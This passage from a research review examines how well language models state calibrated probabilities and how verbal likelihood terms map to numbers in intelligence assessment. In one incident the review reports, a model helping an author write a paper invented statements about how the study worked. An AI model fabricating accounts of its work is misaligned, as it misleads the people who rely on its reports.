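| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +18% | +49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40% | +236% | +562% |

The three bands stand for low, moderate and high confidence, which many officials read as probabilities. The two bands stand for phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy at every level of rounding. A few questions accounted for most of the superforecasters' average losses, and their median loss from rounding to ODNI's bands was only 1.7%.

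Most people's forecasts lose little accuracy on ODNI's scale if readers decode it correctly. But the researchers calculated this loss using the midpoint of each band, and real readers add errors of their own. In the port example, the average reading of "unlikely" in the Wintle experiment loses almost twice as much accuracy as the band's midpoint.

Rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores most near 0 and 100%. With seven equal bands, their scores worsened by an average of 86% for the most extreme forecasts and by under 2% for those around 50%. These figures may understate the practical harm, because the Brier score gives little weight to small differences between small risks. Reporting a 1% risk as 3%, the midpoint of the American "remote" band, adds only 0.0004 to the score. But an insurer who multiplied the reported risk by the value of the tankers in port would calculate an expected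 loss three times too high.

If AI systems now forecast as well as superforecasters, rounding their estimates into bands probably reduces accuracy more than rounding an ordinary analyst's does. But the experiment used human forecasts made between 2011 and 2015, so it can't show that the second digit of a model's 0.42 carries information. An agency with a scored record of its model's estimates could test this by rounding the old estimates and scoring them again.

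### Questions that no tournament asks

A tournament question needs precise wording, a deadline and a public answer, and much intelligence writing has none of these. Of the 3,881 judgements in the Canadian reports, a quarter explained past or present events and another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). Mandel and Barnes excluded these, along with vague forecasts, forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, and scored the remaining 39%. The port estimate could be scored only if someone had defined what counts as closed.

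Tournaments and agencies also ask different mixes of questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 season, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no", and Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That is sound advice for a general tournament, but an agency is more likely to ask about a port because something has already gone wrong there, and a model calibrated on ordinary questions could then underestimate the risk.

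Tournament bots search the open web, while an agency's model might use intercepted messages and reports from human sources, some of which an adversary may have planted. No agency appears to have published scores for a model's forecasts based on such material.

Agencies also publish few scores for their human analysts. Mandel and Barnes note that most agencies do not routinely record whether forecast events happened. According to Friedman, US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Participants in every cohort that Friedman surveyed said that feedback on their accuracy was new to them. An ally who receives the 0.42 can look up how a public version of the model did in a tournament, but the agency's version may have different instructions and documents. The analyst who passed on the figure probably has no score.

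## Benchmark tests of the confidence that language models state

Benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers. The model answers each question and gives the probability that its answer is right, and a program marks the answers. This quickly produces hundreds of outcomes, which a forecasting tournament cannot do.

### Four ways to get a probability

An engineer who can see the probability that a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) can calculate a probability for a whole answer. The engineer writes each candidate answer as a sentence, multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, and divides each product by the sum of all the products. If the product for "The port will stay open" were 1.38 times the product for "The port will close", the result would be 0.58 for open and 0.42 for closed.

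A model's measured calibration depends on how a fact is worded as well as on what the model has learned. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models on 7,731 facts, such as where a person died, and found that most were overconfident when they saw a single wording. Calibration improved when they used five wordings of each fact and averaged the probability of the chosen answer, counting zero for any wording that led to a different answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, this cut the calibration error from 0.11 to 0.03, using a variant of expected calibration error that puts equal numbers of answers in each group. All the models were small, so the gain may not be the same size for the models an agency would use.

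Engineers who cannot see a model's token probabilities can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. They group answers with the same meaning, usually by having a second model judge whether two answers imply each other. A common measure of disagreement among the answers is semantic entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 if five answers agree and 0.50 if they split four to one. Semantic entropy is not a probability, and converting it to one requires a rule fitted to questions with known answers.

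Counting answers also works badly for forecasts. If a model always concludes that the port is slightly less likely to close than to stay open, it will answer "no" 100 times out of 100, and the count will put the risk of closure at zero. An agency should instead ask the model for a probability each time and average the figures.

Another method is to show the model its own answer in a separate check and ask whether it is correct. The probability the model gives the token "true" is then used as the confidence. Some methods combine this check with the agreement among several answers. BSDetector, for example, gives agreement a weight of 0.7 and the check a weight of 0.3, and counts a reply of "not sure" as 0.5. If four of five answers agreed and the model replied "not sure", the confidence would be about 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

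The simplest method is to ask the model for a number along with its answer. A more demanding version is to ask for several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. A model asked who will buy the port's main terminal might give one company 0.55, another 0.25 and "none of the above" 0.20. The last option lets the model state the probability that the right answer is not among its other candidates.

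Most of these methods are out of reach for an ally who receives only the finished report.

| Method | What it requires | Open to an ally with only the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's computations, which many commercial suppliers withhold | No |
| Agreement among answers | The same model, question and documents | No |
| Separate check | A model and the answer | Partly, because the ally's own model can check the text but not the documents behind it |
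| Asking for a number | Nothing beyond the reply | Yes, if the number is still in the text |

An ally could ask its own copy of a commercial model the same question, but without the originating agency's documents it would be testing a different estimate. In practice, the ally relies on the model's stated confidence or whatever other figure the originating agency chose to share.

### From early tests to a comparison of 24 methods

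ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, trace the idea of asking models for their confidence to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues and Lin and colleagues showed that models could express calibrated confidence in suitable conditions. Lin's group trained a model to do so in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that simply asking for a probability gives useful figures even when a model's internals are closed. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

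These groups used different models and questions, which makes their methods hard to rank. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, ran the same tests on 24 "black-box" methods, which use only a model's visible output. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of the question sets had open answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text). Each test used 500 questions from a set, and another model, GPT-5.1, marked the open answers.

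The table gives averages over the four models and these three sets. Random guessing would score 0.5 for discrimination.

| Method | Expected calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasoning, an answer and a number, once | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Ask for candidates with probabilities adding to 1, once | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| The same, asked five times and averaged | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy of five answers | 0.16 | 0.76 |
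| Agreement plus a separate check (BSDetector) | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Prompts that push confidence up or down, combined (SteerConf) | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Asking a model once for an answer and a confidence figure was among the worst methods, though it is the easiest for an analyst. An agency can improve on it by asking for alternative answers and repeating the question five times. The calibration figure for semantic entropy partly reflects the rule used to convert its score into a probability, so discrimination is a fairer basis for comparing that method with the others.

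More elaborate procedures did not always help. In one, several copies of a model with different roles discussed the answer before settling on a confidence. Wang and Zhang suggest that the majority may have drawn the minority towards a wrong consensus. An agency should test whether debate among models makes results more reliable before reporting them as such.

Calibration error varies widely between question sets, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-V3.2, asked once for a number, had a calibration error of 0.07 on TriviaQA and 0.32 on HotpotQA, where it got only 56% of the answers right. Asking five times and averaging cut the HotpotQA error to 0.09. But the same method raised GPT-5-mini's error on CoQA from 0.01 to 0.11, because its single answers were already well calibrated and a few inconsistent repeats lowered its confidence too much. An ally that chose a correction based on a model's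 record on one kind of question could therefore make the model's figures worse on another kind.

### Whether current models are still overconfident

Some language models are far too confident, while others are close to calibrated or even underconfident. The ConfidenceBench tests covered 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 families. The 200 multiple-choice questions were private, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. They covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

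Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). The comparison with people is weak because there was only one volunteer. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newest. GPT-5 did better at its standard reasoning setting (0.117) than at its low one (0.141), but the high setting brought no further improvement (0.121).

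On the questions about unknowable facts, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that. They apparently assigned every option an equal chance when they lacked information. A model that did the same in a yes-or-no forecast would state a 50% chance of the port closing, which would greatly overstate the risk for a port that almost never closes.

Analysts work from documents more often than from memory. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) came closer to that work by testing flagship models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial records. The models searched the files with software tools and answered each question three times. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition, and many irrelevant ones as well in the other. The models stated 90 to 100% confidence in most answers, and the next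 table covers only those answers.

| Model and folder | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 percentage points, and with the smaller folder all 123 of its answers fell in the top confidence group. Recalibrating them all to 83% would not help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more but was not always accurate. Its answers at 80 to 89% confidence were right only 65% of the time in both conditions (20 and 26 answers).

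The test had only 41 questions, so chance alone could shift a model's share of right answers by about 6 points. The grading program also marked some right answers wrong, for example when a date was in a different format. Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the full-folder condition had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but this fell to about half under a provisional re-marking. GPT-5.6 Sol's true gap is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

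The confidence that a model states may also depend more on the model than on the answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)* tested six frontier models on a task about judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to whether the answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Yet average confidence differed greatly and reliably between models. One task can't show that this is general, but identifying an author from a text is close to some intelligence work. If a British agency's model states 95% confidence and an American agency's model states 80%, the difference might be unrelated to the strength of the two cases.

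### Why stated confidence parts from internal confidence

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models learn how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. People who are only 35% confident in an answer usually don't write it down, so the written record that models learn from probably contains too many confident answers. The paper argues for a different kind of model built on numerical data.

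The later stages of training can make this worse. Developers often reward a model with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours guessing. The stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a wrong answer given at 99% confidence scores the same as one given at 10%. Xie and colleagues (2026), as summarised in the study of authors' ages, found that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, whereas training by reward makes models overconfident.

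Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 59% to 64%, but its calibration error there fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. On other subjects, its calibration error rose from 0.47 to 0.52. Before this training, the model gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of its answers, and its wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as its right ones.

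A model's internal state can contain better information about whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined a model's computations at the point where it wrote its confidence. Before special training, the model mostly wrote high digits for both right and wrong answers. Training greatly improved the figures but barely changed the model's internal representations, which suggests that the model already had a weak signal of reliability that it had not been expressing in its answer.

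A model's internal probabilities can also be unreliable. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, earlier research found that training on human ratings distorts them. An agency that replaced the stated 0.42 with a figure from token probabilities would still have to test the new figure against known outcomes.

### Training a model to state better numbers

If rewarding right answers alone encourages overconfidence, developers can add a reward for honest confidence figures. They use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, that gives the best average score for stating the true probability. In a method called RLCR, the model earns 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that result and its stated confidence. Guo and colleagues use an algebraically identical reward, written as 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, where *c*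 is the stated confidence.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is 2*pc* − *c*², which is highest when *c* equals *p*.

| Chance that the answer is right | Stated confidence | Average reward for right answers only | Average reward with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

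The new reward heavily penalizes a wild guess stated with 95% confidence but does not penalize the same guess stated with 10% confidence. The model can still answer every question, as long as it states low confidence in its weak answers.

Training had a large effect on factual questions. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the model's expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model had learned to state higher confidence in answers that were more likely to be correct, as well as to lower its confidence overall. The share of its wrong answers that were strongly overconfident, with a stated confidence above 70%, fell from 89% to 4%.

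The researchers compared their method with cheaper alternatives on five sets of factual questions.

| Method | Expected calibration error | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Separate check on the answer | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| One rule that lowers all the confidence figures | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Training with the Brier-style reward | 0.036 | 3.2% |

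The third row shows temperature scaling, a form of recalibration. It halved the calibration error but left the stated confidence in most wrong answers above 50%. Someone who receives a figure from another agency can apply this kind of recalibration without modifying the model, but only the developer, or an agency with a model it can modify, can do the training.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to mark the steps in its reasoning where it was unsure. These marks could help an assessor write the explanation of uncertainty that British and American rules require, because they identify particular weak steps, whereas a single percentage covers the whole answer. Stated confidence was also useful for deciding when to look for more evidence. A model that searched for documents only when its confidence was low answered 41.6% of questions correctly, compared with 25.9% with no search and 28.4%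 for another setup that always searched. Stated confidence might help answer the Norwegian officers' question of whether more collection would reduce the uncertainty.

For an agency, how well such gains carry over to new subjects matters more than how large they are on familiar questions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then tested it on eight sets of mathematical questions and eight sets of other questions, mostly on general knowledge and reasoning.

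| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects | Discrimination, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Balanced examples first, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The version in the last row addresses a weakness in the method. A model learns only from the figures it tries, and one that nearly always writes 90% or more seldom tries 30%, even when that would get a higher reward. The researchers therefore first showed the model examples spread evenly across the full confidence range. The figure in each example was the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the result of the answer shown, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model had solved a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, a right answer got 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 and a wrong one got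 0.2.

Even after this preparation, the confidence figures on other subjects were off by 18 points on average, and discrimination had improved by only 0.05. Intelligence questions probably differ more from mathematics than trivia questions do. An agency that buys a model "trained for calibration" should ask which subjects the developer tested it on.

### Questions without an answer key

Benchmark questions have one right answer, and nobody has planted false evidence to hide it. An adversary who wants a port to look safe can forge shipping schedules and feed a false report to a human source. If the model relies on this false evidence, its repeated answers will probably all be wrong in the same way, and a separate check by the same model on the same documents would probably approve them. None of the tests described above included deliberate deception, so they cannot show whether stated confidence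 falls when documents are suspect.

Conflicting sources are a milder version of the problem. Sánchez wrote the documents for his 41 questions himself, so each question had a known answer. Irrelevant files alone lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 18 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in most of its answers hardly changed. When two honest reports contradict each other, an assessor has no known answer to check against. The proper response may be a lower rating of analytic confidence, which no benchmark of numeric confidence measures.

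Sánchez found that the six models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 under the provisional re-marking (0 would mean that their errors were unrelated). This limits how well allies can catch errors by comparing the answers of different companies' models. Agreement between a British and an American model is therefore weaker corroboration than agreement between two independent sources, and any documents that both agencies share weaken it further.

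Sánchez recommends asking for a "receipt" for each claim, a pointer to the exact passage that supports it, which a reader can check before signing. He reports that Claude Fable 5, while helping him with the paper, presented accurate tables alongside invented statements about how the study worked, with no visible change in tone. One incident can't show how often this happens, but receipts would catch that kind of error. They are less useful when an ally cannot open the document, as is common with reports from human sources, because the ally then has to take the originator's word that someone checked.

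Some intelligence questions, such as why a foreign leader delayed an attack or whether a laboratory leak started a pandemic, may stay unresolved for decades or forever. Without a known outcome, developers cannot compute a Brier reward and an agency cannot score the model's estimates afterwards. The agency can only test the model on similar questions that have been resolved and assume that its calibration carries over. However, calibration gains shrank even between mathematics and general knowledge, which is a smaller change than this one.

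## Tests of what happens when a model's number becomes a word

Agencies usually replace a model's probability with a word. An ally may then use its own model to summarise the report, so a machine may process the word before any person reads it. Whether a probability such as 0.42 is preserved depends on which word a model picks for the number and which number a model infers from the word. How often a model is right when it uses the word also matters, because answers that are usually wrong should not be labelled "likely".

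### The numbers that models attach to words

Models have only recently begun to handle these words well. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that probability words had very little influence on two early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, until the researchers trained the models on examples. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some English words but not on others, and that they also diverged from people when prompts included gendered roles or Chinese contexts. npj Complexity published that study in 2026, when both models were long out of date.

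Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 newer models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with a 1990 synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies in which people had done the same.

The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, the models generally gave higher numbers than people did, both for positive words such as "likely" and for negative ones such as "unlikely". The upward shift was about 2 points larger for negative words, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant and disappeared when the models also had to explain their answers.

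The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. Few people put it near 37%, because they tend to split between those who take it to mean almost no chance and those who take it to mean about even odds.

The study also added up the numbers for opposite words, which should total 100%. If "unlikely" means 20%, "likely" should mean 80%.

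| Pair of words | Models' total | People's total |
|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| improbable + probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| unlikely + likely | 95.7 | 85 |

By these figures, a person who reads that the port is "likely to stay open" infers a risk of closure 15 points higher than one who reads that it is "unlikely to close". For a model, the difference is about 4 points. If two allies phrased the same judgement in these opposite ways, their officials could therefore see a disagreement even though their models would give similar estimates of the risk.

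Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent across attempts, but it did not bring them closer to people's answers, and it increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once put "impossible" at 90% after reversing the scale. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the text of the question. An agency would have to read the explanations to catch such mistakes, because it could not spot them from the numbers alone.

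### When the model already has an opinion

An analyst's "probable" should mean the same thing whether or not the reader agrees with the analyst. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing ten models sentences in which a named person believes something is "likely", "doubtful" and so on. The models had to estimate that person's probability, not their own.

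When the statements couldn't be checked, such as a claim that someone's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than an individual person typically did. The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The six best models gave the same probability words numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

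The researchers also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting a claim that scientists thought "probable". ChatGPT used "conclude" in the headline about human activity and climate change, but "suggests" and "possible link" in the one about vaccines and autism. Most people would prefer the second headline to a more faithful one, but a model that behaves this way with intelligence reports would weaken the judgements that contradict what it learned in training. Those are often the judgements an ally most needs to see.

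These tests used models from 2024, and the effect may have shrunk since. A forecast also differs from a trivia question because the answer is not yet known. But a model that has learned that major ports almost never close may still interpret a warning of closure as weaker than the writer meant.

### From number to word and back

In a round trip, a model turns a number into a word and then, in a separate conversation, turns the word back into a number. Petridis and colleagues drew 30 numbers at random between 0 and 100 and ran each one through the round trip five times, for a total of 150 trips per model. The error is the difference in points between the first number and the last.

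A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points, so a useful model must do better. The error also has a lower limit, because a model that returns only *k* different numbers cannot represent every value. At best, each number covers a range 100/*k* points wide, and the average distance from a point in that range to its middle is a quarter of the width, or 25/*k*. Any error above this limit comes from using words inconsistently or from badly spaced numbers.

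| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Twelve of the 19 models had an error below 10 points. Four did worse than always answering 50, and Mistral-7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same company, which matters to an agency that can only run a small model on its classified network.

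By the same arithmetic, if estimates are spread evenly and the reader takes the middle of each band, the average error is 4.7 points on the official American scale and 6.0 on NATO's. GPT-5.5, choosing its own words, lost about as little as a perfect user of the American scale would. But the comparison favours the model, because it was turning its own words back into numbers and did not have to use terms that an ally would recognise.

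Some models also chose words inconsistently. GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same word for the same number, while Gemma4 8B gave about three different words in five attempts at the same number. An analyst who ran one estimate through Gemma4 8B on two different days could report a change that had not happened.

Agencies limit which likelihood words their writers can use, so a test with a fixed list is closer to their practice. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on sets of 100 simulated probabilities for an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The models had to describe each set with one of seven likelihood words, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 chose the same word every time for the same input, and its choices were on average 8 points from the middle of the range that experts assign to the word.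 Changing the subject from floods to restaurants hardly affected it. Seven of the other eight models were 24 to 41 points off.

The two studies disagree about the direction of the error. Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate what a model means by "unlikely", because the model attaches a higher number to the word than they do. This assumes that a model means the same number when it writes a word as when it reads one. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the words models chose and found that all nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point. The studies used different word lists, different human references and mostly different models, so an agency can't take a correction from either and should test its own model on its own scale.

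The models also had to describe how uncertain each prediction was by choosing one of seven terms, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". No model scored above 0.40 on a measure of whether the terms followed the true order, where 1 is best. They mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Giving them the summary statistics, so they had nothing to calculate, did not help.

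The test itself may partly explain this. Even its most uncertain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so a sensible person might never have called one "completely uncertain". The spread of a set of predictions also differs from analytic confidence, which depends on the sources. Still, a model that writes "somewhat certain" about nearly everything would probably write "moderate confidence" about nearly everything too, so assessors should not let it fill in the confidence rating.

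### Does the wording follow the model's own confidence?

Researchers can also judge a probability word by how often answers that use it are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected GPT-4o's answers to test questions and gave each phrase the number that best predicted whether answers containing it were right. The table compares some of these numbers, from one set of science questions, with the values that people give the phrases.

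| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's record | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| confident | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The fitted numbers would make "I think" a better sign of a right answer than "very likely". The lower rows are probably based on very few answers, since three unrelated phrases received exactly the same value of 0.355 and it is implausible that a model is wrong every time it says "likely". The fitted values did help on one set of mathematics questions. When GPT-4o's words were read as the probabilities people give them, they were worse than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination of 0.41. The fitted values raised it to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model also worked on others, but not equally well, so allies that use different models would each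 need their own table.

Researchers use the term "faithful" for a hedge (a word or phrase that softens a claim) that matches the model's internal confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a measure of this in 2024 and found that models' hedges followed their internal confidence only weakly. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses the same measure, which splits an answer into its separate claims:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

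Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim from its wording alone, and another model usually estimates it. Internal confidence is measured by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree. The score is 1 minus the gap between the two. Suppose the port stays open in 58 of 100 answers, which gives an internal confidence of 0.58. If "The port will stay open" has an assumed decisiveness of 0.95, the gap is 0.37 and the score is 0.63. "The port will probably stay open", with an assumed decisiveness of 0.70, scores 0.88.

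A model that is nearly always confident could get a high score by never hedging, so researchers average the scores evenly over all levels of confidence. On this averaged score, 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

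*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from calibration. Calibration compares a model's confidence with the facts, while faithfulness compares the model's wording only with its internal confidence. If a model is 95% confident in a false claim and its wording conveys that confidence, the wording is perfectly faithful.

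The measure also suits forecasts badly because it counts repeated answers. If all 100 answers are that the port will stay open, the unhedged statement "The port will stay open" scores higher than an accurate statement of a 42% risk that it will close.

Developers can improve the match between a model's hedges and its confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated unless the prompt explicitly asks for them or the developer trains the model to produce them. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema and colleagues describe one training method. Software samples repeated answers from the model, works out the confidence in each claim, adds the hedge that a fixed table assigns to that confidence, and trains the model on the results. The table drew on research into how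 people in general interpret hedges. A developer could presumably replace it with the British yardstick or NATO's scale to teach the model an agency's official terms.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that corrects the wording after the model has answered and needs no access to the model's workings. The method's results can only be as good as the confidence figure it starts from, and the most reliable figure required many repeated answers from the model.

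Band, Li, Ma and Hashimoto used a different training target in 2024. As Cerda-Mardini and colleagues summarise it, a statement of confidence is calibrated if it lets the reader make calibrated predictions. For the port, such training would reward wording from which a reader infers something near 42%, rather than use of the officially correct word, "unlikely". If readers take "unlikely" to mean 29%, the model would learn to write something else. The ideal wording then depends on the reader, so a model trained on American readers might need retraining before it wrote for Norwegian ones.

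### Words against percentages in seven languages

Most of this research uses English. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, gave 23 openly available models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. They measured confidence in each answer using token probabilities, agreement among ten answers, a hedge in the model's own words and a percentage the model gave. To turn the hedges into numbers, they asked seven to ten native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest probability that each of 80 phrases conveyed, and used these judgements to estimate the values of other phrases.

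Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedges and percentages. Asking for a hedge raised the average calibration error of the token probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28.

The comparison was uneven, so the third and fourth places don't necessarily contradict the case for numbers over words. The models' preference for percentages such as 25, 50 and 75 can't explain much by itself, because rounding to the nearest 5 moves a figure by at most 2.5 points. The scoring probably mattered more, because Terranova and colleagues treated each hedge as a spread of probabilities and each percentage as a single point. A hedge that readers place anywhere from 70 to 95% is scored partly at each level in that range, which reduces the penalty for being too confident.

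The human readers may also have corrected the models' overconfidence. A small model that is wrong a third of the time may write "95%" or "I'm quite sure". If people take the phrase to mean about 80%, it is better calibrated than the percentage. This explanation is conjecture, but if it is right, an agency could get the same benefit by recalibrating the percentages.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of many models, also found that words often did better than percentages.

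Hedges became better calibrated than token probabilities when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let five of the models reply freely. Both were very poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for token probabilities, partly because only about a quarter of the answers were right. Free replies are closer to what analysts ask for, but the researchers did not test percentages in that setting. No model in the study had more than 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

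The models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French. They were also more accurate in English, but the calibration gap remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A German or Italian service that questions a model in its own language may therefore get worse-calibrated confidence figures than an American service gets from the same model. The study did not cover Norwegian or Danish.

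### Hedges in summaries and translations

Allied reports pass through summaries, and models now write many summaries. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a text they should only reword. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for a shadow-free space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase gave the disease as the explanation.

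Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgements agreed with the average of 129 human volunteers more closely than a typical volunteer's did, though the volunteers often disagreed with each other. The table gives the range across five models.

| Task, one sentence at a time | Outputs with changed certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38–64% |
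| Rewrite a scientific finding for a newspaper | 44–75% |
| Paraphrase a radiology finding | 24–38% |
| Simplify a radiology finding for a patient | 13–27% |

Most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. In newspaper rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings and raised it more often than it lowered it, while GPT-5.4 changed 46% and lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. By the same measure, only 24% of human-written news versions changed certainty.

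The rates were lower for whole documents. When models summarised, paraphrased or simplified 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In full radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of the claims. These figures are less reliable because the researchers had not validated the document-level measure against human judgements.

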